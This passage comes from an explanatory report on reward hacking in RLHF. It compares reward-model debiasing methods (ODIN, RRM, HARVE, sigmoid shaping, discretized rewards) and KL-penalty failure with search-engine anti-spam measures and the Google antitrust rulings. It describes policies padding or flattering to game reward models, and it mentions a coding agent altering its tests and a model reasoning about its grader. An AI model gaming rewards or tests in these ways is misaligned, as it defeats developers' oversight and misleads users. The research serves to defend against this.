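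## Can the prompt-independent part of a reward be removed?

A search engineer who stops trusting a static score can set its weight to zero, but the developers of a reward model must first find the prompt-independent part before they can remove it. They have tried changing the model's structure, training data, training objective, trained weights and the scores it returns. Each approach has reduced some bias in tests, but none removes exactly the unwanted features.

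### Separate outputs for quality and length

The simplest case is a bias that the developer can name. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Training adds the two together to predict the judges' choices, using the ordinary loss. Two extra terms push the heads apart:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L) and |W_Q · W_L|

Here r_Q and r_L are the outputs of the quality head and the length head, W_Q and W_L are their weights, L is the length of the response, and ρ is the correlation. The left-hand term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's output is uncorrelated with length and the length head's output is perfectly correlated with it. The right-hand term is zero when the heads read perpendicular directions in the model's internal state. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

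In the test data, judges chose the longer response 66% of the time. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The removal seems to lose little accuracy, but ODIN's quality head still favored the longer response more often than the judges did. It agreed with the judges in 82.4% of pairs where they chose the longer response and 45.4% where they chose the shorter one. This implies that it scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. This may be because ODIN's training measures the correlation between score and length over a whole batch, which mixes responses to different prompts, while a policy learns only from gaps between responses to the same prompt.

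Chen and colleagues trained policies on the quality head, with PPO and another reinforcement learning algorithm. Among policies with similar average answer lengths, GPT-4 and human raters both preferred those trained with ODIN. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, later trained a small policy on an ODIN quality head with PPO, but its answers grew to four times their original length, longer than under the ordinary reward, and it won none of its comparisons with the model it had started from. The KL weight was only 0.005, so the policy could move far from the responses on which ODIN had learned to ignore length.

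ODIN also leaves every other bias in place, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing one feature can shift optimization onto others.

### Splitting the model's internal state

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate useful from useless information without naming any bias. Their reward model works in five steps:

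1. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces an internal vector, h.
2. An encoder turns h into two vectors. One, z_c, should hold what causes human preferences, and the other, z_n, should hold the rest.
3. The reward head sees only z_c, and a penalty limits how much information z_c can carry.
4. A decoder tries to rebuild h from both vectors, so whatever z_c leaves out has to go into z_n.
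5. An adversarial head tries to predict the judges' choices from z_n. Training reverses the signal that this head sends back, so the encoder learns to make it fail.

Yang and colleagues tested the method by planting a bias in the training data. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data they added it to 30% of each, so it no longer helped predict which response was chosen. Training on the biased data instead of clean data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the new model's by only 1.7.

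It isn't obvious why this worked. If judges tend to choose longer responses, length helps predict their choices. The adversarial head pushes information about length out of z_n, so it would naturally go into z_c, which the reward head reads. The planted phrase also predicted the choices in training, so the same argument applies to it. The limit on what z_c can carry may have kept the phrase out, but nothing in the objective marks a feature that predicts the labels as spurious.

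Yang and colleagues tested the method by training policies with PPO. On two mathematics benchmarks, the policy trained with the method solved an average of 74.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. The experiment also shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the policy trained on it will perform. InfoRM, a rival method that limits information without splitting it, picked the better solution in 66.1% of test pairs, close to the ordinary model's 67.9%. But the policy trained on InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, far fewer than it did before reinforcement learning.

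### Adding answers to other questions

A reward model can learn to favor lists because both responses in a training pair normally answer the prompt, so the data contain no examples in which an irrelevant list loses. *RRM* ("robust reward model"; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates such examples from responses to other prompts.

They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine S, how much better one response serves the prompt. The responses alone determine A, which covers artifacts such as length, bold text and stock phrases. S affects the judge's choice, C, and a robust reward model should behave as if A does not. Ordinary data can't always show whether A affects C. If the better response is always also the longer one, a model that scores quality and a model that scores length fit the labels equally well.

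For each prompt, RRM takes the prompt's own two responses and four "foreign" ones, which are the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples. Six responses make 15 pairs:

| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two responses | 1 | As the judge decided |
| One own, one foreign | 8 | Own response wins |
| Two foreign | 6 | Tie |

Suppose the prompt asks how to repot an orchid. A plain answer about orchids beats a bulleted answer about tax returns, and the bulleted answer ties with a plain answer about train tickets. Neither of the tied answers helps with orchids, so Δf is close to zero for that pair, and the tie pushes Δg towards zero as well.

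With 14 new pairs for each of 700,000 originals, the data would have grown to more than 10 million pairs, most of them too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model on the original pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a new pair only if the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final set had 2.4 million pairs, including the originals, so the ordinary model's error was below 0.2 on about two-thirds of the new pairs it scored.

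Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from safety and difficult chat comparisons, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO, using each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to every prompt. The table shows the policies' results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
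|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the plain win rate by only 2. Most of the improvement came from answers getting much shorter while winning about as often as before. ODIN, which targets length alone, achieved most of the length-controlled gain, so the results provide little evidence about other biases.

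The ties made almost no difference, although they are the pairs that should push Δg to zero. A reward model can satisfy all the added pairs and still keep its bias by giving a bonus for lists only in responses that fit the prompt. Foreign responses would then get no bonus, so they would tie with each other and always lose to the prompt's own responses. But a list would still raise the reward of a response that answers the prompt, as nearly all of a competent policy's responses do. The policies' answers did get shorter, so RRM evidently reduces the bias in practice, but its added pairs don't guarantee this.

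Neither RRM nor the reweighting method of Mao and colleagues needs anyone to name a bias. RRM adds new pairs, while the reweighting method postpones some of the existing ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also adds data, but by generating new answers with a causal graph that separates the attributes that determine quality from spurious ones.

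### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Instead of weakening the prompt-independent part, a developer can strengthen the part that depends on the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reason that if a response does what the prompt asked, it should be possible to work out the prompt from it. They built a decoder to test this:

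1. They collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text with a small number of active features, converted each response into a list of numbers.
3. They trained the decoder to predict the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, from this list. The four responses to a prompt differ in style, so the decoder does best if it relies on what they have in common.
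4. The squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings is the response's error, s. A low error means that the response reflects its prompt well.

They then changed the reward model's loss to

−log σ((r_w − r_l) + k · (s_w − s_l))

where w marks the chosen response, l the rejected one, and k sets the weight of the decoder. Ordinary training would adjust r_w − r_l until it explained the judges' choices. Here the whole bracket has to explain them. If the best value for the bracket is 1 and the decoder term is −0.5, because the chosen response reflects the prompt better, the reward model has to learn a gap of 1.5. If the decoder term is +0.5, it has to learn a gap of only 0.5. In effect, the reward model learns to subtract k · s from the score it would otherwise give.

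The decoder ranked original responses above longer or more flattering rewrites in 87.7% of pairs. It may partly have been detecting the rewriting, because only one response in each pair was a rewrite. It did no better than chance, at 48.7%, when ranking chosen responses against rejected ones. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoder adds something the judges' labels don't contain.

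A 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. Lu and colleagues also trained their own version of RRM on the same 70,000 pairs, changing how it handled ties.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| RRM, reproduced | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
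| With intent decoder | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

In the original experiment, RRM improved safety and hurt reasoning, but here it did the opposite. The differences between categories may therefore depend more on the training setup than on the method. With a smaller reward model of 2 billion parameters, RRM had the higher weighted average, 75.5% to 74.5%.

Lu and colleagues used the reward model to choose the best of eight responses, without training a policy. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the plain win rate unchanged.

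The method doesn't require a list of biases, but it needs an exception for refusals. A good refusal doesn't do what a harmful prompt asks, so the decoder scores it as a poor match. Lu and colleagues switched off the decoder term when the chosen response had a much higher error than the rejected one. This exception applied to about 7% of the training pairs, and safety accuracy still fell slightly. The decoder can also favor an answer that is on topic but false.

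### Editing a finished reward model

All the methods so far require training a reward model. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) instead edited an existing one. They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers that cover 13 patterns of hacking, such as citing fake authorities, removing necessary caveats and answering a slightly different question. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, a language model introduced one flaw into a good answer while keeping its length and structure. Lawyers helped write the good answers, and law students reviewed the pairs.

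Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but some did far worse on particular patterns. One preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs where the other answer had lost its caveats.

A reward model of this type computes its score as w · h, where h is its internal state after reading the prompt and response, and w is a fixed vector of weights. HARVE changes only w:

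1. For each pattern it targets, it finds the example pairs where the reward model prefers the hacked answer.
2. It averages the difference in h between the hacked and good answers. This gives one direction per pattern.
3. It computes P, the projection onto the space that these directions span.
4. It replaces w with w − α · P · w, where α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a model's internal state has just two numbers, accuracy and fake authority, with weights w = (3, 1). A hacked answer that is 0.5 lower on accuracy and 2 higher on fake authority than the good answer scores 0.5 higher overall. With α = 1, the weights become (3, 0), and the hacked answer scores 1.5 lower than the good one. With α = 1.5, they become (3, −0.5), and it scores 2.5 lower.

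The reward model ignores the feature when α is 1 and penalizes it when α is higher. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose α separately for each model by testing different values, and the eight they chose ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. The edited models therefore all penalize these features, and could mark down an honest answer that has some of them.

Accuracy on the targeted patterns rose by 21.1 points on average, 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuning methods. On the other patterns, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points.

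HARVE needs example pairs for each pattern, so its users must know the patterns in advance. Nobody has yet trained a policy on the edited models in this work, and a policy might find a hack that the examples don't cover. The edit also isn't limited to prompt-independent features, since one of the patterns it targets, answering the wrong question, depends on the prompt.

### Flattening the scores

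Fu and colleagues apply a saturating transform, the kind of curve that search engines use for static features, to the whole reward:

reward for training = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the score of the policy's response, and r_ref is the score of a reference response that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the probability that a judge would prefer the policy's response to the reference.

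Suppose a list adds 0.2 to the original score. It adds about 0.05 to the transformed reward when the response scores the same as the reference, but only 0.003 when the response scores 4 higher. The policy can still gain from lists at first, but it gains little from taking them to extremes. The transformation shrinks a 0.2 gain from better accuracy in the same way. In search, by contrast, an engineer can flatten the credit for links without changing the relevance score.

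When a policy of 2 billion parameters was trained with PPO on the raw reward, its length-controlled win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.1%. With the sigmoid transform, the rate was 70.8%. Rescaling rewards linearly between their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, so keeping the reward within bounds may matter more than the exact curve. Raising the KL weight also reduced hacking. The main comparison used a weak KL penalty, which probably made the raw reward look worse than it would in a carefully tuned run.

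The transform mostly improves stability. Fu and colleagues report that it did little to improve a run's best checkpoint but gave developers much longer to stop training before quality collapsed. It made little difference to one of the four base models, which hadn't collapsed without it.

The effect was also smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because GRPO has no critic. In PPO, the critic is a network that predicts future rewards, and very large rewards can destabilize it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute too. If all the responses to a prompt score far above the reference, the sigmoid shrinks the differences between their rewards, and the division enlarges them again.

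### Treating near-equal scores as ties

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address these small differences in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They had reward models score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, so a wrong answer scored slightly higher than a correct one.

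An ideal reward model would score better answers higher and equally good answers the same. Benchmarks mostly test the first. Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two separately, calling them discriminative ability and specificity. They count two scores as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance.

A simple example shows why a reward model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose good answers score 1 and bad ones score 0, plus a random error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Every good answer then outscores every bad one, but two good answers almost never get the same score. With a tolerance of ε, discriminative ability (the share of good–bad pairs in which the good answer leads by more than ε) is 1 − ε²/2, and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. Replacing every score above 0.5 with 1 and every other score with 0 makes both measures perfect.

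In practice nobody knows where to put the threshold, so the method groups the scores of each batch of responses:

1. It scores each response several times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is.
2. For each pair of responses, it calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount, Δ.
3. It groups responses so that this probability is high for every pair in a group.
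4. It replaces each score with the rank of its group.

In the earlier example, GRPO gave eight equally accurate responses, four with lists, rewards of +1 and −1. If 0.2 is small compared with Δ, all eight fall into one group and get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the lists. It also learns nothing from equally small differences in accuracy.

On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, the method raised one reward model's specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. Both changes were smaller for the other three models.

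Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies with GRPO to see whether the exchange was worthwhile. In one experiment, 80% of the reward model's training pairs favored following instructions and 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly". The policy trained on the raw scores gradually filled its answers with "possibly" and got worse at following instructions. The policy trained on grouped scores hedged only modestly and did not get worse at following instructions.

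They also trained policies on four public reward models, with two KL weights and three benchmarks. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they counted none of the other 14 as significantly worse. But each result averages only three runs. In one case the average score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run failed badly. That run made the standard deviation 28 points, so the drop didn't count as significant.

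The method can be used without identifying the bias, but it requires choosing Δ, the largest difference in score to treat as meaningless. Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ using 13 handwritten prompts, and the values ranged from 0.08 to 10 because reward models use different scales. A bias much larger than Δ would still separate responses into different groups.

### Good writing is prompt-independent too

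Even a perfect method for removing g(y) might not be desirable, because whether a feature depends on the prompt doesn't determine whether it deserves credit.

| | Deserves credit | Doesn't deserve credit |
|---|---|---|
| Same on every prompt | Clear sentences, correct grammar | Padding, unearned confidence |
| Depends on the prompt | A correct answer | Agreeing with the user's mistake |

Removing everything in the top row would stop the reward model from favoring padding, but also from favoring clear sentences. The model would still favor agreeing with the user's mistakes.

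RRM's ties have this problem. If the prompt is about orchids, a well-written answer about tax returns has to tie with a badly written one about train tickets. That is reasonable, because neither answer helps someone who wants to know about orchids. But in an additive reward, it would also remove the credit for good writing when both answers are about orchids. The causal graph leads to the same result, because it treats everything that depends on the responses alone as an artifact.

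HARVE provides some direct evidence that style carries information. Liu, Bo and colleagues estimated a general style direction by comparing the internal states for long and short good answers, then removed only that direction. One reward model's accuracy fell by 15.4 points on the targeted patterns and by 11.2 on the others. Another model's accuracy rose by 8.6 and 4.0 points, respectively. The same edit can badly damage one reward model and improve another, even though the average change was close to zero.

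The usual tests can't show how much credit a feature deserves. A length-controlled win rate corrects for length even when an answer is longer because it explains more. Accuracy on preference data has the opposite problem, since it counts a bias as correct if the judges share it. ODIN's loss of 0.9 points could mean that it discarded useful information or that it stopped copying the judges' bias.

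A developer can learn more by asking people to compare versions of the same answer with and without a feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Their results would support keeping much of the reward for lists but cutting the reward for jargon. However, this only works for features that someone has thought to test, and preferences may depend on the amount, since people who like one list in an answer may not like five.

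## Which lessons carry over from search to model training, and which do not?

A developer whose model starts padding its answers can stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the reward. Google has no such control over the web. It can push a review farm down the results, but the owners still have their articles and can try again. Some farms that disappeared from the results after one update came back later.

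### Who controls the optimizer

The history of search spam is long partly because Google could never remove its opponents. After each new rule, thousands of site owners still knew what had worked before and had a reason to look for a way around it. A lab, by contrast, controls the optimizer that exploits its reward. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, nobody outside the company could go on training it. Developers therefore needn't expect an endless contest just because Google got one, although bad behavior can carry over to the next model if they train it on the old one's answers.

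The lab's optimizer also learns much faster than a site owner. A site owner who edits a page has to wait for Google to crawl it again, and then sees only a rank, which other people's edits also affect. A policy that writes eight responses to each of 60,000 prompts gets 480,000 exact scores. It can find a weakness in its reward model within a single run, while site owners took years to work out what Google rewarded.

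Being able to stop training helps only if the developer knows when to stop. In experiments by Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer watching the proxy would have seen no reason to stop. Google needed human raters for the same reason, since it couldn't tell from a page's PageRank whether the links to that page were genuine. Whoever runs either system needs a measure of quality that nothing in the system is optimizing, so this lesson carries over fully.

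### Where the KL penalty fails

Developers also use the KL penalty as an automatic brake. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very high values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve:

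e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

Suppose the probability that a response from the starting model scores above x is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. Only one response in a billion scores above 1,000, but those that do average 1,500. A new policy could behave like the old one 99% of the time and produce one of these responses the other 1%. Its average reward would be about 15 points higher, but its KL distance from the starting model would be only 0.15. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the KL penalty would be 0.015, far too small to offset the gain.

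It could achieve the same gain with an even smaller KL distance by favoring higher scores. If one in 100,000 of its responses came from those that score above a million, the average would again rise by 15, and the KL distance would be about 0.0003. By contrast, if the starting model's scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL distance of at least 112.

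Nearly all of the new policy's responses are the same as before, so users get no more value from it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards at almost no KL distance from the starting model and are no more useful than it. If the error and the true value are instead independent and both light-tailed, and there is no limit to how good a response can be, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty.

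The proof shows that these bad policies exist, but a training run might never find one. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored unusually high, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL distance of 13.35, about the same as that from choosing the best of 1.7 million responses. These models were probably light-tailed, though no search can cover every possible string, and larger or newer reward models could behave differently.

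If errors are light-tailed, why did Gao and his co-authors see quality fall? Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes random errors on mediocre ones, those within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average out to zero, and their standard deviation is 2, twice that of quality itself. Among the very highest scores, nearly all the responses are then mediocre ones with lucky errors. Their average quality levels off at one standard deviation above the mean, however high the cutoff. (Kwa and colleagues put this limit at zero, but the better responses in the mediocre group need less luck to pass the cutoff.)

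Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. A different measure of distance may not solve the problem either. Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed comparing the situations two policies end up in instead of the actions they take, but Kwa and colleagues reply that KL distance has the same weakness when measured this way.

Link counts are heavy-tailed too, and search engineers' remedy of flattening the credit for them carries over well. If a developer applies a sigmoid to every score, as Fu and colleagues did, a response with an extremely high score that appears 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. The sigmoid has to come before the averaging. If the developer flattens the average instead, a few extreme raw scores can push the result close to the maximum, and the policy can then gain only by reducing its KL distance.

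Capping rewards does harm when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program. If the developer clipped its rewards, the program would treat a large loss the same as a ruinous one.

Neither remedy does much about a small bonus that applies everywhere, such as 0.2 points for a list, because it involves no freak scores.

### The price of faking quality

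Spammers have to pay for domains, links and articles, but a policy can add 500 words to an answer without losing reward unless the developer penalizes length. How much this difference matters depends on how the scoring rule uses features such as length.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) studies a game between an institution that publishes a rule for accepting applicants and applicants who can change their features at a cost. Suppose a place in a search engine's list of approved sites is worth $10,000, and faking one point of quality costs $2,000. Any site within five points of the cutoff will pay to reach it. If the engine wants only sites with a true score of at least 60, it can set the cutoff at 65, because a site with a true score of 59 would have to spend $12,000. The rule then accepts the right sites, but those with true scores from 60 to 64 have to fake points to get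 in.

If faking a point cost $1, the engine would have to raise the cutoff by 10,000 points. So this method works only if features are expensive to fake and the price is known. A policy can very easily make an answer longer or add bold text, so no cutoff on those features can separate good answers from padded ones.

The KL penalty applies to every change in the policy, but its size depends on how rare a response was under the reference model, not on whether the response games the reward. If a type of response has share p under the reference model, the penalty for producing it every time is β · log(1/p). With β = 0.1, the penalty for going from lists in 10% of answers to lists in every answer is 0.23. For going from solving a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it every time, the penalty is 0.69, three times as large.

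Kleinberg and Raghavan ask a more useful question in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*: when does a scoring rule lead people to improve instead of gaming it? In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features. Suppose an author can spend an hour in any of these ways:

| One hour of | Words added (hundreds) | Sources added | Score at 1 point per hundred words and 3 per source |
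|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Padding | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Copying references | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

With these weights, the author does research. If both features counted equally, padding would earn 6 points and research only 4. Now suppose software lets the author copy six sources an hour. Twenty minutes of padding and twenty minutes of copying then produce as many words and sources as an hour of research. No choice of weights can now make research the best use of the author's time, and neither can any other scoring rule in which adding words or sources never lowers the score.

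This is an instance of Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result that a scoring rule can get people to choose an activity only if no mix of other activities produces at least as much of every feature with less effort. If any such rule works, a weighted sum of the features also works. A search engine that can't find suitable weights therefore needs a new feature that improves with research but not with copying.

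Their condition is a good test for a reward too. If padding and a confident tone can produce every feature the reward model responds to, reweighting those features won't make the policy more accurate, and the developer has to add something like a check of the final answer. The assumption of limited effort carries over less well, because a policy can usually pad an answer without making it less accurate. Web authors who cut research to add headings produce worse pages, but a policy that adds headings may only make its answer longer. The assumption is more realistic when the policy can use only a fixed number of tokens.

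### Punishment

Penalties deter site owners who fear losing future traffic, but they can also work in training, where the policy doesn't need to anticipate them. Suppose a trick adds 1 point when the grader misses it, and the grader detects it 80% of the time. If the grader only withholds the point when it detects the trick, the trick still gains 0.2 points on average, so training makes it more common. Subtracting another 0.5 points for each detection turns that gain into an average loss of 0.2, so training makes the trick rarer.

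The arithmetic and the weakness are the same as for paid links. The 20% of tricks that go undetected still earn a full point each. If these tricks share a form that the grader tends to miss, training will favor that form, much as link-farm detection favored irregular farms.

Some of Google's reasons for moving from penalties to discounts don't apply in training. Nobody can get a policy penalized by pointing bad links at it, and no honest business loses income when a developer subtracts reward. Developers can therefore use penalties more freely than Google can. False positives still matter, though, because a policy penalized for legitimate citations will write fewer of them.

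Deterrence in the ordinary sense would need a policy that reasons about how someone will grade it, like the reward-seeker that Meinke describes.

### Secrecy

Google keeps its signals secret, so site owners have to guess at them. But the engineer HJ Kim thought the quality score would be easy to reverse engineer because it is mostly static. Kim was talking about rivals with access to Google's search logs, not spammers, though the reason applies more widely. If two sites appear together in 1,000 sets of results, their relevance scores vary from query to query while the difference in their quality scores stays the same, so anyone can estimate that difference by averaging over the results. A reward model's preference for lists is easy to learn for the same reason, because every prompt provides evidence about the same fixed preference.

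In the Justice Department's notes, Kim also distinguishes the formula from the data. Leaked Google documents had named parts of the ranking system without giving the curves and thresholds. Kim said the documents alone weren't enough to reconstruct the signals, but the data probably would be. In the department's other set of notes, Pandu Nayak thought even hundreds of queries with their results would be enough to approximate certain signals. Both were speaking to an expert witness for Google, which was trying to avoid having to share the data.

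After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on September 2, 2025 on what data Google must share with qualified rivals. The government and a group of states had asked for several facts about each page in Google's index, including its popularity, quality and spam scores. Judge Amit Mehta refused to include popularity and quality. The remedy was meant to share the benefit of Google's enormous supply of user data, and he found that the quality measures come largely from other sources, such as the links behind PageRank. The plaintiffs also hadn't shown how much the popularity measure relied on user data.

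Google does have to disclose the spam scores, along with basic facts such as when it first saw each page, because they would help rivals avoid crawling junk. Each rival gets a single snapshot. The court expressly left open whether disclosing the quality and popularity signals would let rivals copy Google's ranking, so its decision isn't evidence that secrecy works. In the final judgment that December, the judge also required rivals to requalify every year. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that he was concerned a company might obtain the data and then abandon its plans to compete.

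Google appealed in January 2026. Its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, argued in an affidavit that fighting spam "depends on obscurity". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes her warning that the spam scores could leak from a rival. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate sites, and with the scores they could pick the ones Google trusts most. Google has an obvious interest in this argument, but buyers of expired domains already do something close to what she describes. A single snapshot would become less useful to them as Google updated its scores.

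MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May the judge refused to suspend the disclosures because they were still months away. The government has also appealed. When the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9.

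Hiding the scoring formula does very little to prevent reward hacking in model training. The policy has no access to the reward model's weights, but training can still exploit the reward model's flaws because everything the policy writes gets a score. A spammer would have a similar advantage if they could look up Google's spam score for any page before publishing it.

Secrecy is more useful for a test that plays no part in training. If a developer uses it only to choose among 16 checkpoints, the choice passes at most four bits of information from the test to the final model, whereas a training run passes on hundreds of thousands of scores. The test gradually becomes less useful if the developer uses it to adjust one run after another, because each choice passes on a little more information.

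### Fresh feedback

Search engines also learn from what users do with the results. Google's Navboost system counts how often people click on each page for each query, by location and type of device. Nayak said it uses the latest 13 months of data. A page that gamed its relevance and quality scores can drop in the rankings if people keep choosing other results.

But clicks are another proxy. Nayak said Google avoids simply predicting them because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether users had a good experience. They also depend on position, since the top result gets about twice as much traffic as the second. If two equally good pages are in those positions, an engine that compares raw click rates will score the top one twice as high and keep it there. Dividing each page's click rate by the usual rate for its position removes the difference. Google found this bias in an early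 signal, and one of its engineers developed a version that corrected for it.

More click data may bring only modest improvements. The court cited an estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of desktop results that Bing's users click on from 23.5% to 24.8%. The court thought the effect could be larger on phones, where Bing has far fewer users.

A reward model can't keep a table like Navboost's, because a policy rarely writes the same response twice. In search, thousands of people may click on one page for one query, so clicks can correct the relevance score for that exact pair. Ratings of a chatbot's answers have to generalize to answers nobody has rated, so the reward model mostly learns about features that many answers share. If users like flattery, the reward for it rises in every conversation, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

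Manipulation also works differently in training. A site owner can pay people to click, while a policy can't give itself a thumbs-up but can learn to write answers that get one. False ratings are therefore less of a problem for developers than sincere ratings of answers that please people without helping them.

The closest equivalent of fresh clicks is to retrain the reward model on people's comparisons of new responses from the current policy. This can expose a trick that was too rare to appear in the original data. It works only if the judges dislike the trick, so new judges who also prefer longer answers will confirm the old bias. Google can drop a signal altogether, and Nayak said it does so when the signal performs poorly, when a better one is available, or when changes on the internet have made it less effective.

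### Search countermeasures and their counterparts

The comparison doesn't extend to hacks that exploit a single task. A coding agent that alters the tests it is supposed to pass exploits its access to the test files rather than a bonus that applies to every prompt. The remedy is to protect those files, and the history of static scores is of little use for that.

For hacks that do work across prompts, most search countermeasures have some equivalent in training, but the evidence for them varies a great deal.

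| Search countermeasure | Nearest counterpart in training | Evidence in search | Evidence in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening the credit for links | A sigmoid on each reward | Moderate: it helped on fixed collections, with no published test against spammers | Moderate: it prevented collapse in small PPO runs but hardly improved the best checkpoint |
| Spreading trust from checked sites (TrustRank) | A KL penalty for distance from the reference model | Moderate: almost no spam in the top groups of one sample of 748 sites | Weak: Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it no better than stopping early, and Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail |
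| Ignoring bad links (later versions of Penguin) | Discarding a known bias, as ODIN does for length | Weak: Google published no measure of the benefit | Mixed: it worked in the original tests and failed in a later one |
| Demoting a site | Subtracting reward for a known trick, as HARVE does | Strong for a site that Google catches, weak as a deterrent | Moderate for the reward model's accuracy, with no policy trained on the result; optimization may shift to other features |
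| Predicting raters' judgments of quality (Panda) | Retraining on pairs that separate a feature from quality | Weak: Google mostly reported how much the results changed | Moderate: disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% |
| Scoring a rented section separately from its host | Adding answers to other prompts, as RRM does | None yet: the European settlement dates from August 2026 | Moderate: a large gain after correcting for length, a small one before |
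| Randomizing the order of nearly equal pages (a proposal) | Treating nearly equal rewards as ties | A mathematical proof, with no test on a real engine | Mixed: clearly better in 10 of 24 comparisons |
| Keeping signals secret | Keeping a test out of training | Weak: mostly statements by Google | Weak: a plausible argument without a direct test |
| Learning from clicks | Collecting new ratings of the current policy | Moderate: a small estimated gain for Bing | Mixed: new ratings can reveal tricks, but users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery |
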